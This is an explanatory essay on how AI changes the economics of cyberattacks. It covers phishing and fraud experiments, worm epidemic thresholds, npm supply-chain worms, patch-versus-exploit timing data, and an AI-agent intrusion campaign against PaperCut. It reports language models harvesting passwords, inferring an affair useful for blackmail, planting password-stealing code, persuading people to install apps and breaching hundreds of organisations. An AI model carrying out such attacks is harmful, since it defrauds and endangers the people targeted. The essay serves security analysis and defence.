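Researchers tested whether AI could raise the profit per victim, using half a million emails from 150 employees of the energy company Enron. A conventional search tool found just over 300 passwords for $1.50, but about three in ten of its hits were false. A language model found more than 600 for $60 to $100, with fewer than 5% false hits. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also worked out from one employee's emails that he was having an affair with a colleague, the kind of secret a blackmailer looks for. Processing everyone's emails with that model would have cost several thousand dollars.

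In another test, the researchers gave Claude 3.7 control of five web servers running different software. The model altered the login code on all five to send users' passwords to the researchers, but failed to restart one server. It also wired $500 through a bank's website using $3 of computing. In the bank experiment, however, a researcher passed the model's commands to the browser by hand. The bank also asks customers to confirm transfers to new recipients, so a thief could not have taken money this way.

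The prices are from early 2025 and are already out of date. *Mako* (2026) describes an AI system for breaking into websites that worked through 104 benchmark targets for $479, or about $4.61 for each one it solved. Benchmark targets contain flaws by design, so a success against real websites would cost more. But an attacker who pays $5 per attempt and earns $500 from a success breaks even with one success in 100 attempts.

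People were still involved in real attacks at the start of 2026. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an AI developer reported in November 2025 that attackers had used its models for 80–90% of the work of an intrusion, leaving only the critical decisions to people. As of February 2026, nobody had reported a real attack that general-purpose AI carried out from start to finish. The systems lost track of what they had done and could not recover from simple errors. Better models make these errors less often, so this limit is unlikely to last.

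Automated attacks weaken the argument that there are too few attackers to attack most weak targets, because they raise *k*, the number of break-ins each attacker can complete in a year. If the number of attackers and *k* both stay fixed while the network grows fiftyfold, the compromised share falls to a fiftieth of its earlier level. If AI also raises *k* fiftyfold, the share stays the same, and if *k* grows faster than the network, the share rises.

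### Fraud written for each victim

Herley classed spear phishing, in which an attacker writes a deceptive email for a particular person, as an attack that does not scale. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI changes that. They divided 101 people, recruited mainly around universities, into four groups. Of those who received ordinary phishing emails, 12% clicked on the link. The figure was 54% for an email by human experts, 54% for emails that an AI system wrote after searching the web for each recipient, and 56% when a person also corrected the AI's work. The experts wrote a single email for their whole group, so the test did not compare AI with humans who research each recipient.

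According to the study's preprint, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), researching one person and writing the email took about 34 minutes by hand. The AI system did both for an estimated four cents, plus one cent to send the email.

On these figures, AI makes Herley's problem of finding viable victims much easier. Suppose a successful fraud brings in $136, as the preprint assumes. An expert who spends half an hour on each email, at the average American wage, needs about one success in eight emails to break even. An AI system, at five cents per email, needs about one in 2,700. If one person in 10,000 is viable, the expert must find signs that are well over a thousand times as common among viable people as among others, while the AI system needs signs only about four times as common. If more than one person in 2,700 is viable,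 the AI system can email everyone and still profit.

The calculation leaves out the work of turning a click into money. Heiding and colleagues also omit this work, and had to use data from legitimate marketing to estimate what share of clicks lead to a payment. At the median rate of 2.35%, automated phishing earned $65.70 an hour more than an average American job, while human experts earned $31.10 an hour less than that job. At the lowest rate, 0.6%, both earned less than the job would have paid.

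A much larger experiment found lower click rates. Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, sent emails to 7,741 employees of a German university as part of its security training. About 10% of recipients clicked on AI-personalised emails, which cost less than three cents each, compared with about 4% for generic emails. When a researcher spent seven minutes on each of 100 emails, 24% of recipients clicked.

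The difference between 4% and 10% probably overstates the effect of personalisation, because most of the generic emails went to staff about whom the researchers had found nothing online. In small comparison groups of staff who did have public information, between 3.3% and 7.6% clicked on generic emails. But a real attacker might do better, since the university had warned everyone that a phishing exercise was coming, and Czybik and colleagues used fairly small, self-hosted models. Staff with the most public information clicked least, though, and the emails to them kept fewer concrete details from their profiles.

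Fraudsters can also find viable victims by talking to them. Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 people who had worked in romance-baiting scams, most of them trafficking survivors. In these scams, workers message a stranger for weeks to build a relationship, then persuade the victim to put money into a fake investment. Early on, they ask about jobs, families and investment experience, and they drop people who have little money or keep expressing doubts. In one division of about 300 people, 87% did this scripted conversational work, which AI could do with far more strangers at once.

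The same researchers had 22 volunteers exchange messages for a week with a person and an AI system. The volunteers believed both were human. At the end, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The AI system persuaded 46% of the volunteers, and the human partners persuaded 18%. The experiment was small, the two partners recommended different apps, and the human partners were university staff with six hours' training and less practice than real scammers.

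### Getting paid is still hard

Gressel and colleagues interviewed 34 insiders about AI from late 2024 onwards, and all of them said they used ChatGPT in their daily work. But AI had not taken over the whole scam. Trafficked workers were still cheaper than an AI service, although falling prices could reverse that. Senior staff also still handled the final stage, in which they persuaded victims to hand over large sums and managed the fake investment sites and the laundering. Gressel and colleagues expect people to keep doing that work even when AI runs the earlier conversations, because a mistake at the end can waste weeks of preparation.

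Evidence from criminal forums also suggests that getting paid is harder to automate than writing code or messages. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) searched these forums for discussions of AI from November 2022 to July 2026, and its authors read several thousand of the threads. They found that AI had caused little disruption up to the end of 2025. It helped mainly in schemes that already relied on automation and earned little per victim, such as filling websites with text to attract advertising.

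From January 2026, many more forum users began using AI for programming. Since then, users have often announced a finished project and later complained that it makes no money. Some also reported that victims of romance fraud had become warier as automated messages spread, so automating attacks can reduce the number of people who fall for them. However, the forums mostly attract low-level criminals, and Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that more professional groups may use AI in ways that never appear there.

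If breaking in becomes easy while getting paid stays hard, the number of compromised endpoints can grow much faster than criminals' income. Victims would still lose money. A dental practice, for example, has to pay for a morning of cleanup and loses a day of bookings even if the intruder never finds a buyer for the patient records.

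## Attacks that spread from machine to machine

In the cases so far, an attacker or the attacker's AI system starts every attempt. A worm is a program that copies itself from one machine to the next, and each machine it takes over attacks others. The attack rate *a*, which the earlier calculations held fixed, therefore rises with the number of compromised machines. This is the main reason to believe that a network multiplies attacks but not repairs.

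### When an infection dies out

Suppose every machine has links to *k* others. A compromised machine infects each healthy neighbour at a rate of *β* per hour, and defenders repair a compromised machine after *T* hours on average. Repair removes the worm but leaves the flaw, so the machine can catch the worm again. If *i* is the compromised share, then

change in *i* per hour = *βki*(1 − *i*) − *i*/*T*.

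The first term counts new infections, each of which requires a link between a compromised machine and a healthy one. The second counts repairs. While *i* is small, the infection shrinks if *βkT* is less than 1. This product is the number of machines that one compromised machine infects before defenders repair it.

With 50 links per machine and repair in 24 hours, the infection dies out only if *β* is below 1/(50 × 24), or about 0.0008 infections per link per hour. At that rate, a compromised machine infects one other every 24 hours. With 500 links and the same *β*, it infects one every 2.4 hours, so defenders have to finish each repair in under 2.4 hours.

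Above this limit, called the epidemic threshold, the compromised share settles at 1 − 1/(*βkT*). With a slightly faster worm, at 0.001 infections per link per hour and 50 links per machine, each compromised machine infects another every 20 hours. If defenders need 19 hours to repair a machine, the worm dies out. If they need 24 hours, a sixth of all machines stay compromised, and if they need 36 hours, 44% do. A growing backlog lengthens repair times, so it can make an infection permanent that would otherwise have died out.

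The condition does not depend on the total number of machines, so a trillion machines with 50 links each are no more prone to an epidemic than 20 billion with 50 links each. In this model, growth helps the worm only if it gives each machine more neighbours to infect.

### Hubs

Real machines have very different numbers of links, so mathematicians write the network as a table with a row and a column for every machine and a 1 wherever two machines have a link. The largest eigenvalue of this table, *λ*₁, takes the place of *k*. If every machine starts with the number 1 and in each round swaps its number for the sum of its neighbours' numbers, then after many rounds the numbers grow by an average factor of *λ*₁ per round, much as an infection grows from one generation to the next. One can think of *λ*₁ as the network's effective connectivity, which is 50 if every machine has 50 links.

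In general, an infection dies out if the infection rate divided by the repair rate is below 1/*λ*₁, as *An Epidemic Threshold Set for Networks* (2026) states formally. *Got the Flu (or Mumps)?* (2010) extends this to many other kinds of infection, including ones where repaired machines are immune for a while. But exceeding the threshold doesn't always lead to a large outbreak. *Thresholds for virus spread on networks* gives the example of machines arranged in a ring, where each has two neighbours and becomes immune after repair. The infection can only spread left or right until chance stops it, so it stays small.

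The effective connectivity lies between the average and the largest number of links, according to *Spectral properties of complex networks* (2018), and one hub can push it far above the average. Imagine a million machines with 50 links each, and add a single server with a link to all of them. The average number of links rises only from 50 to 52, but *λ*₁ rises from 50 to about 1,025. For a worm that was exactly at the threshold with 24-hour repairs, defenders now have 70 minutes. (This assumes that the server, once infected, can attack through all its links at the full rate.)

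The physicists Romualdo Pastor-Satorras and Alessandro Vespignani studied scale-free networks, where most machines have few links but a few have very many. *A Stochastic Model of Active Cyber Defense Dynamics* (Xu, Lu and Li, 2013) summarises their result that the epidemic threshold of such a network is zero. In an infinitely large one, even the slowest infection persists, however quickly defenders make repairs. This is because a hub with *k* links raises *λ*₁ to at least √*k*, and the largest hub keeps growing as the network grows.

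A real network is finite, so its threshold stays above zero. If the largest hub has a million links, *λ*₁ is between 1,000 and a million. Defenders can also raise the threshold by protecting the hubs. If the owner of the server in the example secures it against the worm, the effective connectivity falls back to 50 and defenders have 24 hours again, whereas securing one ordinary machine would make almost no difference.

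So the premise about networks is most plausible where growth produces larger hubs that nobody protects. Xu and colleagues claim more generally that reactive defence is always at a disadvantage in a well-connected network. In their version of the condition, *λ*₁ multiplies the attacker's ability to spread but not the defender's ability to repair, because antivirus software on one machine cures only that machine. If connectivity, as measured by *λ*₁, rises tenfold, defenders have to repair machines ten times as fast to compensate.

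This describes repairs made one machine at a time. An automatic update that closes the flaw on nine machines out of ten cuts the number of neighbours a worm can infect from 50 to about 5. Xu and colleagues treat automatic patching separately because attackers may already control many machines by the time the patch comes out.

### Slammer

On 25 January 2003, a worm called Slammer began spreading through a flaw in Microsoft's SQL Server, a database program. Microsoft had already released a patch. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) estimated that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds in the first minute. Within ten minutes, the worm had infected more than 90% of vulnerable machines, at least 75,000 in all. Infections by an earlier worm, Code Red, which reached about 359,000 machines in July 2001, doubled about every 37 minutes.

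Slammer spread so fast because the whole worm fitted into a single packet of 404 bytes, which it could send without first opening a connection to each address and waiting for an answer, as Code Red had to. Each infected machine sent out about 4,000 copies a second on average. The worm would have spread even faster if its own traffic hadn't clogged the network.

A doubling time of 8.5 seconds means that each infected machine infected another about every 12 seconds. To push Slammer below the epidemic threshold by repair alone, defenders would have had to clean each machine within 12 seconds of its infection. Repair within a day would have been about 7,000 times too slow. Within an hour, many network operators blocked the type of traffic Slammer used, which reduced the congestion, but by then the worm had infected nearly every vulnerable machine.

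### How fast a quarantine must be

Blocking a worm's traffic is much quicker than repairing machines. In *Internet Quarantine*, Moore, Shannon and colleagues (2003) simulated how quickly the blocking would have to happen. They assumed 360,000 vulnerable machines, as in the Code Red outbreak, with each infected machine probing ten random internet addresses a second. The older address system, IPv4, has about 4.3 billion addresses, so an infected machine needs about 20 minutes to find a victim.

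They compared two responses, and counted each as fully effective if no more than 1% of vulnerable machines had the worm after 24 hours. With blacklisting, defenders block all traffic from each machine they know to be infected. This worked only if they reacted within 20 minutes, before the average infected machine had found its first victim. With content filtering, defenders block any traffic that contains the worm's code, wherever it comes from, and this gave them two hours to react.

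Filtering gives defenders more time than blacklisting because one description of the worm stops every copy, while a blacklist needs a new entry for each infected machine. This contradicts the premise that networks multiply only attacks, because a filter rule can spread as easily as a worm, provided somebody has recognised the worm and its code doesn't change from copy to copy.

Faster worms leave defenders much less time to respond. If each infected machine made 100 probes a second, defenders had 3 minutes with blacklisting or 18 minutes with filtering to keep the infection to 10% of vulnerable machines. At 1,000 probes a second, they had 2 minutes even with filtering. Slammer probed at about four times that rate, though it had fewer vulnerable machines to find.

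All these figures assume that every machine on the internet takes part. When Moore and colleagues had only 75% of customer networks filter traffic, with a two-hour reaction time, the Code Red-like worm still reached more than a quarter of vulnerable machines. Filtering by the 40 largest internet providers kept it below 5%, because they are hubs for most traffic between networks. But against a worm making 100 probes a second, even the 100 largest providers could not keep the infection below 18%, however quickly they reacted, because the worm spread through the 0.3% of paths between networks that they did not cover.

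The number of endpoints does matter in these simulations, because a worm that probes random addresses can reach any vulnerable machine on the internet. If endpoints grew from 20 billion to a trillion and the share with the same flaw stayed constant, there would be fifty times as many vulnerable machines. If random probing still worked, an infected machine would then find its first victim in 24 seconds instead of 20 minutes, and defenders using blacklists would have only 24 seconds to respond.

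### Defence that spreads too

If repair is slow because it happens one machine at a time, defenders could make the repair spread too. In 2003 somebody released Welchia, a worm that tried to remove another worm, Blaster, from the machines it entered. Xu and colleagues modelled a contest of this kind, in which healthy machines try to clean their compromised neighbours while compromised machines try to infect their healthy ones. In this model, *λ*₁ no longer affects which side wins.

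The contest becomes symmetrical, but defenders can still lose. In one simulation with 2,000 machines, a compromised machine tended to recover when more than a third of its neighbours were secure. Defenders who started with 40% of the machines took over the whole network, and those who started with 20% lost all of it. Defenders with superior tools recovered every machine after starting with 2%, but when the attackers' tools were superior, defenders lost every machine even after starting with 98%.

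Part of the symmetry comes from a choice in the model. The reactive version counts how many neighbours are compromised, so a machine with more links faces more attacks. The version with spreading defence uses only the share of neighbours on each side, so extra links help neither side. But the claim doesn't entirely depend on this choice. *Optimizing Active Cyber Defense* (Lu, Xu and Yi, 2016) uses a simpler model in which any machine can reach any other, and the stronger side still wins. Extra links have no net effect if they strengthen both sides equally.

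Even after such a "good worm" removes malware, people may still have to reinstall systems and restore data by hand, because, as Lu and colleagues point out, the malware may have damaged or deleted files. They also find that when detection is expensive enough, defenders should stop relying on spreading defence alone. A worm can also do harm merely by spreading. Slammer contained no destructive code, but *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) links its traffic to failures of emergency-call terminals in Bellevue, Washington, and of some Bank of America cash machines. A benevolent worm that searched for victims equally fast would cause similar congestion, and a mistake in its code would reach every machine it repaired.

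A repair tool that spreads to other people's computers without permission would also break laws such as the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and the UK Computer Misuse Act, which have no general exception for repairs. An owner may have good reason to refuse the repair, for instance if a hospital device works only with the old software. A company may run a spreading repair tool on its own machines, but it can usually install the repair from a central server, which is easier to control and stop.

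### Why worms like Slammer became rarer

Random-scanning worms of this size became much less common after the mid-2000s, partly because they could reach fewer vulnerable machines. Defenders still could not repair machines in seconds. Microsoft switched on the Windows firewall by default in 2004, and home routers increasingly blocked unsolicited traffic to the machines behind them. Automatic updates reduced the number of machines with a given flaw. Criminals also had less reason to write such worms, because a botnet earns money only while its owners go unnoticed. It is hard to say how much each change contributed.

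Patches and firewalls did not end the danger of worms. In 2017 the WannaCry worm spread around the world through a flaw in Windows file sharing that Microsoft had patched two months earlier. Machines inside an office network also often accept connections from one another that a firewall would block if they came from outside.

IPv6, the newer internet address system, has 2^128 addresses, too many for a worm to search at random. Even if a trillion machines had the same flaw, one machine sending 4,000 random probes a second would need quadrillions of years to find the first. Future worms will need another way to find victims, such as address books, stolen passwords, or the messages that AI agents exchange.

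### Worms in software packages

Since 2025, worms have spread through connections that programmers open on purpose. JavaScript programmers build software largely from packages, ready-made pieces of code that they download from a public registry called npm. Installing a package can immediately run a program on the machine, and no firewall stops it because the user asked for the download.

In September 2025, a worm called Shai-Hulud compromised more than 500 npm packages, according to *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025), an alert from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. The worm searched infected machines for access keys and passwords. It then logged in to npm as the compromised programmer and put its code into more packages, according to NCSC New Zealand's *Widespread supply chain compromise impacting npm ecosystem* (2025). Trent (2026), in *Self-Propagating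 Supply-Chain Worms Are Now Routine*, wrote that such attacks went from novel to ordinary during 2026.

The ChainDrop worm attack began on 4 August 2026. Muncaster (2026) reported in *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* that attackers took over the GitHub account of a programmer who maintains keyv, a package with about 127 million downloads a week. Microsoft found that when the worm obtained a key for publishing on npm, it listed every package the key's owner could change. It then downloaded the latest version of each, added itself, raised the version number and published the result. The packages still worked as users expected, so installing them gave users no reason for suspicion.

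The links in this network run from each publisher to everyone who installs that publisher's packages. A publisher of popular packages is a hub, and an attacker who steals a single key can infect every package the hub distributes.

Security firms differ on how many packages were infected. BTW Media cites StepSecurity's count of 444 packages and 2,212 malicious versions, while TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages* attributes its much higher figure to Aikido. The two billion monthly installs in Muncaster's headline are the packages' normal traffic and are little guide to how many machines were infected. Unit 42 (2026), the research group of Palo Alto Networks, detected ChainDrop running in ten separate environments, though it can observe only part of the internet. None of this evidence shows an outbreak on the scale of Slammer, but infected packages can reach machines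 that hold credentials for many others.

ChainDrop was also harder to recover from than an ordinary worm, because it got in with valid keys rather than through a flaw that a patch could close. Microsoft advised organisations to replace every key the worm might have seen, working from a clean machine, and to rebuild affected systems. But Microsoft also found code designed to cause damage if someone revoked a stolen key, although Unit 42 found that its sample of the worm never installed this code.

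Certificates of origin gave false reassurance. Muncaster quotes Aikido's finding that infected versions had valid certificates because the attackers had released them through the project's own publishing process. The certificates accurately recorded where the packages came from, but this kind of certificate doesn't show whether a package is safe.

The ChainDrop worm looked up where to send stolen data in a public record on the Ethereum blockchain, so the attackers could redirect every copy that consulted the record by changing it once. They did this on the first day of the outbreak. According to Unit 42, they registered a new address at 15:15 UTC, and the first connection to it came by 16:10. Defenders who had blocked only the old address then had to block the new one too.

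Defenders can also use npm as a hub, because it can withdraw a malicious version for everyone at once. Withdrawal doesn't recover stolen keys or remove copies that companies have stored locally, but it can stop the worm from spreading if done soon enough. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 machines install an infected version every hour and one in 500 of them holds a key to similarly popular packages. Each infected publisher then leads to two more every hour. For each to lead to fewer than one more in total, npm has to withdraw each infected version in under 30 minutes on average.

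Delaying installation would give defenders more time to withdraw a malicious version. Microsoft recommends a setting in npm's installation program that ignores any version younger than a chosen age. If nine in ten of those 1,000 machines waited a week before installing anything new, defenders could take an average of five hours to withdraw a version, instead of 30 minutes. The wait only helps if somebody inspects new versions in the meantime, and inspection can miss even familiar code. *Is Shai-Hulud back?* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Aikido found four newly published npm releases containing a worm that researchers had already documented. Waiting also delays security fixes, which leaves machines with the old flaw for another week.

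## The race between exploiting a flaw and patching it

The risk of delaying a security fix by a week depends on how soon attackers use the flaw. The premise that detection and repair together take longer than the attack covers two races. In the first, attackers try to use a flaw before defenders patch it. The second starts once an intruder is inside, and the attacker's speed is then measured by breakout time, which is how long it takes to move from the first machine to another or to gain higher privileges. Defenders who patch too late can still win the second race by stopping the intruder before breakout.

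Most data on this race comes from companies that sell security. Google's Mandiant investigates break-ins for clients, VulnCheck sells information about which flaws attackers use, Qualys sells software that finds and patches flaws, and Verizon sells security services alongside phone and internet connections. All four sell more when customers worry about being too slow, but they also see attacks that few others record.

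### How long attackers take

Time to exploit is the time between a flaw's public disclosure and its first known use in an attack, and it is negative if the attack came first. Companies measure it from different dates. Mandiant counts from the release of the patch, according to Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines*. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 2026* (Garrity, 2026) counts from the day the flaw appears in the CVE catalogue, a public list that numbers each known flaw. Garrity acknowledged in Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure* (2026) that some flaws are public before they have a number. An attack that VulnCheck dates before publication may therefore have come after a public warning.

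Mandiant's average time from a patch's release to a flaw's exploitation has fallen steeply. The security company Duo lists averages of 63 days for 2018–2019, 44 days for 2020 and early 2021, and 32 days for 2021–2022; the 2023 average was 5 days. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* gives −1 day for 2024 and an estimated −7 days for 2025. In *M-Trends 2026*, Mandiant's Kutscher (2026) concludes that attackers now routinely exploit flaws before a patch exists.

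In Mandiant's 2023 sample, attackers used 97 of the 138 flaws before a patch came out. A negative average time from patch to exploitation doesn't by itself prove that attackers used most flaws before they were patched. If attackers used one flaw 100 days before its patch and nine others three days after theirs, the average would be about −7 days, although defenders had a patch in nine cases out of ten.

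That sample contains only flaws that attackers used, and they never use most flaws, so it doesn't measure how soon they attack a typical one. Grouping flaws by the year they were disclosed, as Mandiant did for 2023, also makes attackers look faster in recent years than they were. A flaw disclosed in 2025 that attackers first use in 2027 can't yet count towards the average for 2025.

VulnCheck instead sorts flaws by when attackers first used them, however old they are. Its median for 2025 was 120 days after publication, compared with Mandiant's average of −7. In the first half of 2026 the median fell to 80 days. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) gives the full spread, which is more informative than either number:

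| First known attack | 2025 (884 flaws) | January–June 2026 (495 flaws) |
|---|---|---|
| On or before the day of publication | 256 (29%) | 116 (23%) |
| 1 to 31 days later | 80 (9%) | 75 (15%) |
| 32 days to a year later | 228 (26%) | 156 (32%) |
| More than a year later | 320 (36%) | 148 (30%) |

In the first half of 2026, attackers began using almost as many flaws within a month after publication as they did in all of 2025, while attacks on or before the day of publication became slightly less frequent. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) combines these two groups when it describes early exploitation as steady, at roughly 200 flaws within 31 days of publication. Faster patching is most useful against attacks that come soon after publication, which is the group that increased. However, half a year is a short period, and some of the increase may come from better monitoring.

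Google's researchers found a similar pattern, counting 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025 (Greig, 2026, in *Google*). They attribute the rise more to attackers quickly exploiting published flaws than to a surge in new zero-days, which are flaws that attackers use before the software's maker knows about them. The totals depend heavily on what a company counts. For 2025, Google counted 127 exploited flaws, VulnCheck counted 884, and Rapid7 (2026), another security company, counted 146 because it included only newly disclosed flaws with high severity scores.

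### How long defenders take

Verizon's annual breach report (2026) covers incidents from November 2024 to October 2025, before the boom in finding flaws with AI. It found that 31% of breaches began with an exploited flaw, making this the most common way in for the first time in the report's 19 years. Infosecurity Magazine's *Verizon DBIR* gives 20% for the previous edition. Mandiant's figure for its own investigations in 2025 was 32%.

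Defenders became slower over the same period. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) reports that organisations had fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on CISA's list of known exploited flaws, down from 38% the year before. The median time to patch a flaw fully rose from 32 to 43 days. Verizon attributes the decline to a growing number of flaws, and CIS's *Security Stagflation* reports that the median organisation faced roughly 50% more critical flaws than a year earlier.

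Qualys supplied patching records for Verizon's analysis, but *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) gives Qualys's own median time from detecting a flaw to closing it as only 9 days. Qualys counts each machine with a flaw as a separate instance, whereas an organisation has fully patched a flaw only when it has patched the last affected machine. A company that patches half its laptops in 9 days and the last one on day 43 could fit both figures. A median time to closure can also leave out machines that nobody ever patches. We can't learn much from either figure about a dental practice that has no software to look for flaws.

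Qualys also measured what share of these instances remained open after CISA listed the flaw as exploited. In 2025, 35% were still open after 28 days, up from 27% in 2024, and about 9% had no prospect of closure in the near future. This gives a rough idea of who wins the race. If the open share halves every 18.5 days, it reaches 35% on day 28. (The estimate is rough partly because the clock starts at CISA's listing, which can come well after the patch.) The share of machines still open when the first attack comes is then:

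- 9% if attackers take 63 days
- 30% if they take 32 days
- 83% if they take 5 days
- 99% if they take four hours.

At this patching speed, the drop in Mandiant's average between 2018 and 2023 took defenders from mostly winning the race to mostly losing it. Attackers would gain much less by getting even faster, because most machines are still unpatched after five days. If defenders halved the share of unpatched machines every two days, only 18% would be unpatched on day 5, but 94% would still be unpatched after four hours.

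The same records are more consistent with a bad year in 2025 than with a fixed limit on the capacity to repair flaws. Customers fell behind that year. The number of instances Qualys recorded rose by 78%, from 296 million in 2024 to 527 million, while the number closed within 28 days rose by about 59%. Abbasi concludes that no increase in staff or tools can close a gap of this kind. But over four years, instances rose nearly eightfold while closures within 28 days rose about ninefold, from 38 million to 343 million, and the share still open after 28 days fell from 45% to 35%. These totals depend on how many customers Qualys has and how many flaws CISA lists, so they don't measure the capacity of any one organisation.

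### What a patch gives away

Releasing a patch also shows attackers where the flaw is. Suppose the maker of the dental booking software adds a line of code to make the upload form reject programs. Anyone who has both versions can compare them and see that only the upload form has changed and that the old one accepted programs. An attacker then has to work out how to exploit the flaw, but no longer has to search the whole program for it.

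A software maker can keep its announcement of a patch vague, but it has to give customers the new version, and anyone who has both versions can compare them to find what changed. A company that runs the software on its own servers can fix the flaw for every customer without giving anyone a copy. When customers run the software themselves, a patch protects those who install it but increases the danger to those who don't. Automatic updates reduce this danger by shortening the time between a patch's release and its installation.

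Comparing the patched and unpatched versions of a program used to take skilled work, which gave slower customers some time to install the patch. Google's researchers think attackers may now be using AI to automate the comparison, because it is easier or cheaper than looking for unknown flaws.

### PaperCut, hour by hour

A campaign against PaperCut, a program that schools and offices use to manage and charge for printing, shows how short that time has become. On 27 August 2026, PaperCut's maker published an advisory about two flaws that together let an outsider run code on a PaperCut server. Markovic (2026) reports in *AI agents exploited PaperCut flaws to breach 395 organizations* that the company confirmed attackers were already using the flaws. It released emergency patches and urged customers to restrict public internet access to the server.

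Four days later, an attacker who was probably Russian-speaking started a new campaign. The security firm GreyNoise, which runs decoy systems to observe attackers, reconstructed it almost to the second. At 14:44 UTC on 31 August, the attacker opened an empty workspace and downloaded the advisory, a vulnerable version of the software and a patched one. The attacker directed AI agents that ran a DeepSeek model inside Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. By 15:54 the agents were comparing the two versions, developing exploits and assembling lists of targets. At 18:39, just under four hours after the start, they were running commands on a victim's server in Australia. By 21:00 they had administrator rights over the victim's whole network.

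The mass attack began at 08:30 the next morning. The agents got into 11 organisations in 26 seconds and 78 within an hour. When a bug appeared in their own software that afternoon, they found and fixed it automatically. By the last break-in, at 15:45 on 2 September, they had compromised at least 440 systems at 395 identified organisations in 48 countries. Nearly half the systems were in education.

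The attacker gained full control of the network at only 12 of these organisations, taking between 5 and 144 minutes each time. GreyNoise notes that the attacker didn't follow up on every break-in immediately, so the low number doesn't show that the other organisations stopped the intrusion. The agents had already collected passwords or other credentials from 280 of the systems.

Blackpoint Cyber's *Death by a Thousand PaperCuts* describes the same campaign from files that the attacker had left exposed on a server. Blackpoint found no new attack technique. AI mainly saved labour in research, debugging, tracking targets and retrying after failures. A file from 1 September sorts 291 failed targets by what had gone wrong, so that the next attempt could address each cause. The tools could work on 200 targets at a time and repeat the process up to 100 times. A human team would have found this tedious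 and might not have bothered with a school's print server.

At least one target escaped because it was behind Cloudflare's web application firewall, a filter that inspects requests before they reach the server. Such a filter can protect a server that still has the flaw.

The first break-in came four days after the advisory, so faster patching alone would have protected many of the victims. A CISA directive that Garrity cites calls for patching especially dangerous flaws within as little as three days. An organisation that met this deadline would have patched before the campaign began, but one that took 9 days, the median Qualys reports, would not have. Defenders had those four days only because the attacker started late. AI agents that started as soon as the patch came out could have reached their first victim the same afternoon. Other attackers were already using the flaws when the advisory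 appeared, so even an immediate patch would have been too late for their victims.

### Attacks before anyone has a patch

Fast patching cannot help before a patch exists. The two PHP flaws known together as PHP2Shell, for example, affected Palo Alto's firewalls and became public on 21 October 2026. *PHP2Shell explained* (Kerner, 2026) describes mass patching worldwide, but somebody had leaked the flaws before they became public, according to OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026). CJ Moses reported on Amazon's security blog that the company's decoy sensors had recorded an attempt to exploit them on 17 October, four days before disclosure.

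OffSeq, a smaller security firm with its own decoys, recorded its first attempt on the evening of 20 October, about 16 hours before the fix. The time to exploit was therefore −4 days by Amazon's records and about −16 hours by OffSeq's. Anyone with only a few sensors would probably have seen their first attempt after the fix and reported a positive number. As companies install more sensors, measured times to exploit can fall even if attackers don't get faster.

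The number of attempts is also a poor guide to the number of successful break-ins. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that mass activity began shortly after the patches came out, and *PHP2Shell attacks began four days before patches, Amazon says* (Riley, 2026) reports that attempts soon reached millions. Yet SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* described mass attacks as still "elusive". By 28 October, *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) had reported 24 compromised firewalls. One of the intrusions reached a network with links to the US government, so the damage was not necessarily small.

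Many servers will stay vulnerable for a long time. Arghire notes that a large number run outdated versions of PHP. OffSeq lists versions from 5.4 onwards as affected, but fixes only for 7.4 and later. Owners of servers running earlier versions have to upgrade, which can break their websites.

### A hundred thousand recorded flaws

Defenders also have many more flaws to deal with. KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026) reports that VulnCheck's count of flaws recorded in 2026 passed 100,000 on 13 November. Another counter, CVE.ICU, had 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) reports that by mid-year FIRST, an association of incident response teams, had already raised its forecast for 2026 to about 66,000.

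Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the increase in reported flaws to people searching for them with AI. Some of the increase comes from changes in record-keeping. According to Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of flaws and attacks, more organisations are now allowed to assign CVE numbers, so more flaws get one.

The number of flaws that attackers exploit has grown much more slowly than the number recorded. In the first half of 2026, VulnCheck recorded 10% more newly exploited flaws than in the preceding six months, while the number of recorded flaws rose by 45%. Newly exploited flaws amounted to 1.4% of newly recorded ones, down from a peak of 2.7% in late 2023. Flaws found with AI were no more likely to be exploited than others. Attackers had exploited 14 of the 1,061 that Garrity could identify, or 1.3%.

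The 1.4% is the number of flaws that attackers began using in a period divided by the number recorded in that period. These are largely different flaws, so the figure does not give the chance that attackers will ever use a given flaw. In the first half of 2026, 30% of newly exploited flaws were more than a year old, and attackers may still turn to many of this year's flaws later. Zero Day Clock does not combine the two counts into a single ratio, partly because wider access to CVE numbers inflates only the count of recorded flaws.

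Attacks can also increase while the ratio stays low. If it stays at 1.4% and the number of recorded flaws doubles, the number of exploited flaws doubles too.

Still, defenders don't have to patch 100,000 flaws at top speed if they can tell which ones matter. Abdullahi (2026), in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*, recommends looking at evidence of exploitation, how exposed a machine is and how much harm its failure would do, in addition to the severity score. The difficulty is the same one that Herley described for criminals looking for profitable victims: when the targets are rare, most of the cases flagged can be false alarms. Suppose attackers will use 1,400 of 100,000 flaws, and a prediction method flags 80% of those and 8% of the rest. Defenders then have about 9,000 urgent patches instead of 100,000, but only about one in eight fixes a flaw that attackers will use, and the method misses another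 280 that they will use.

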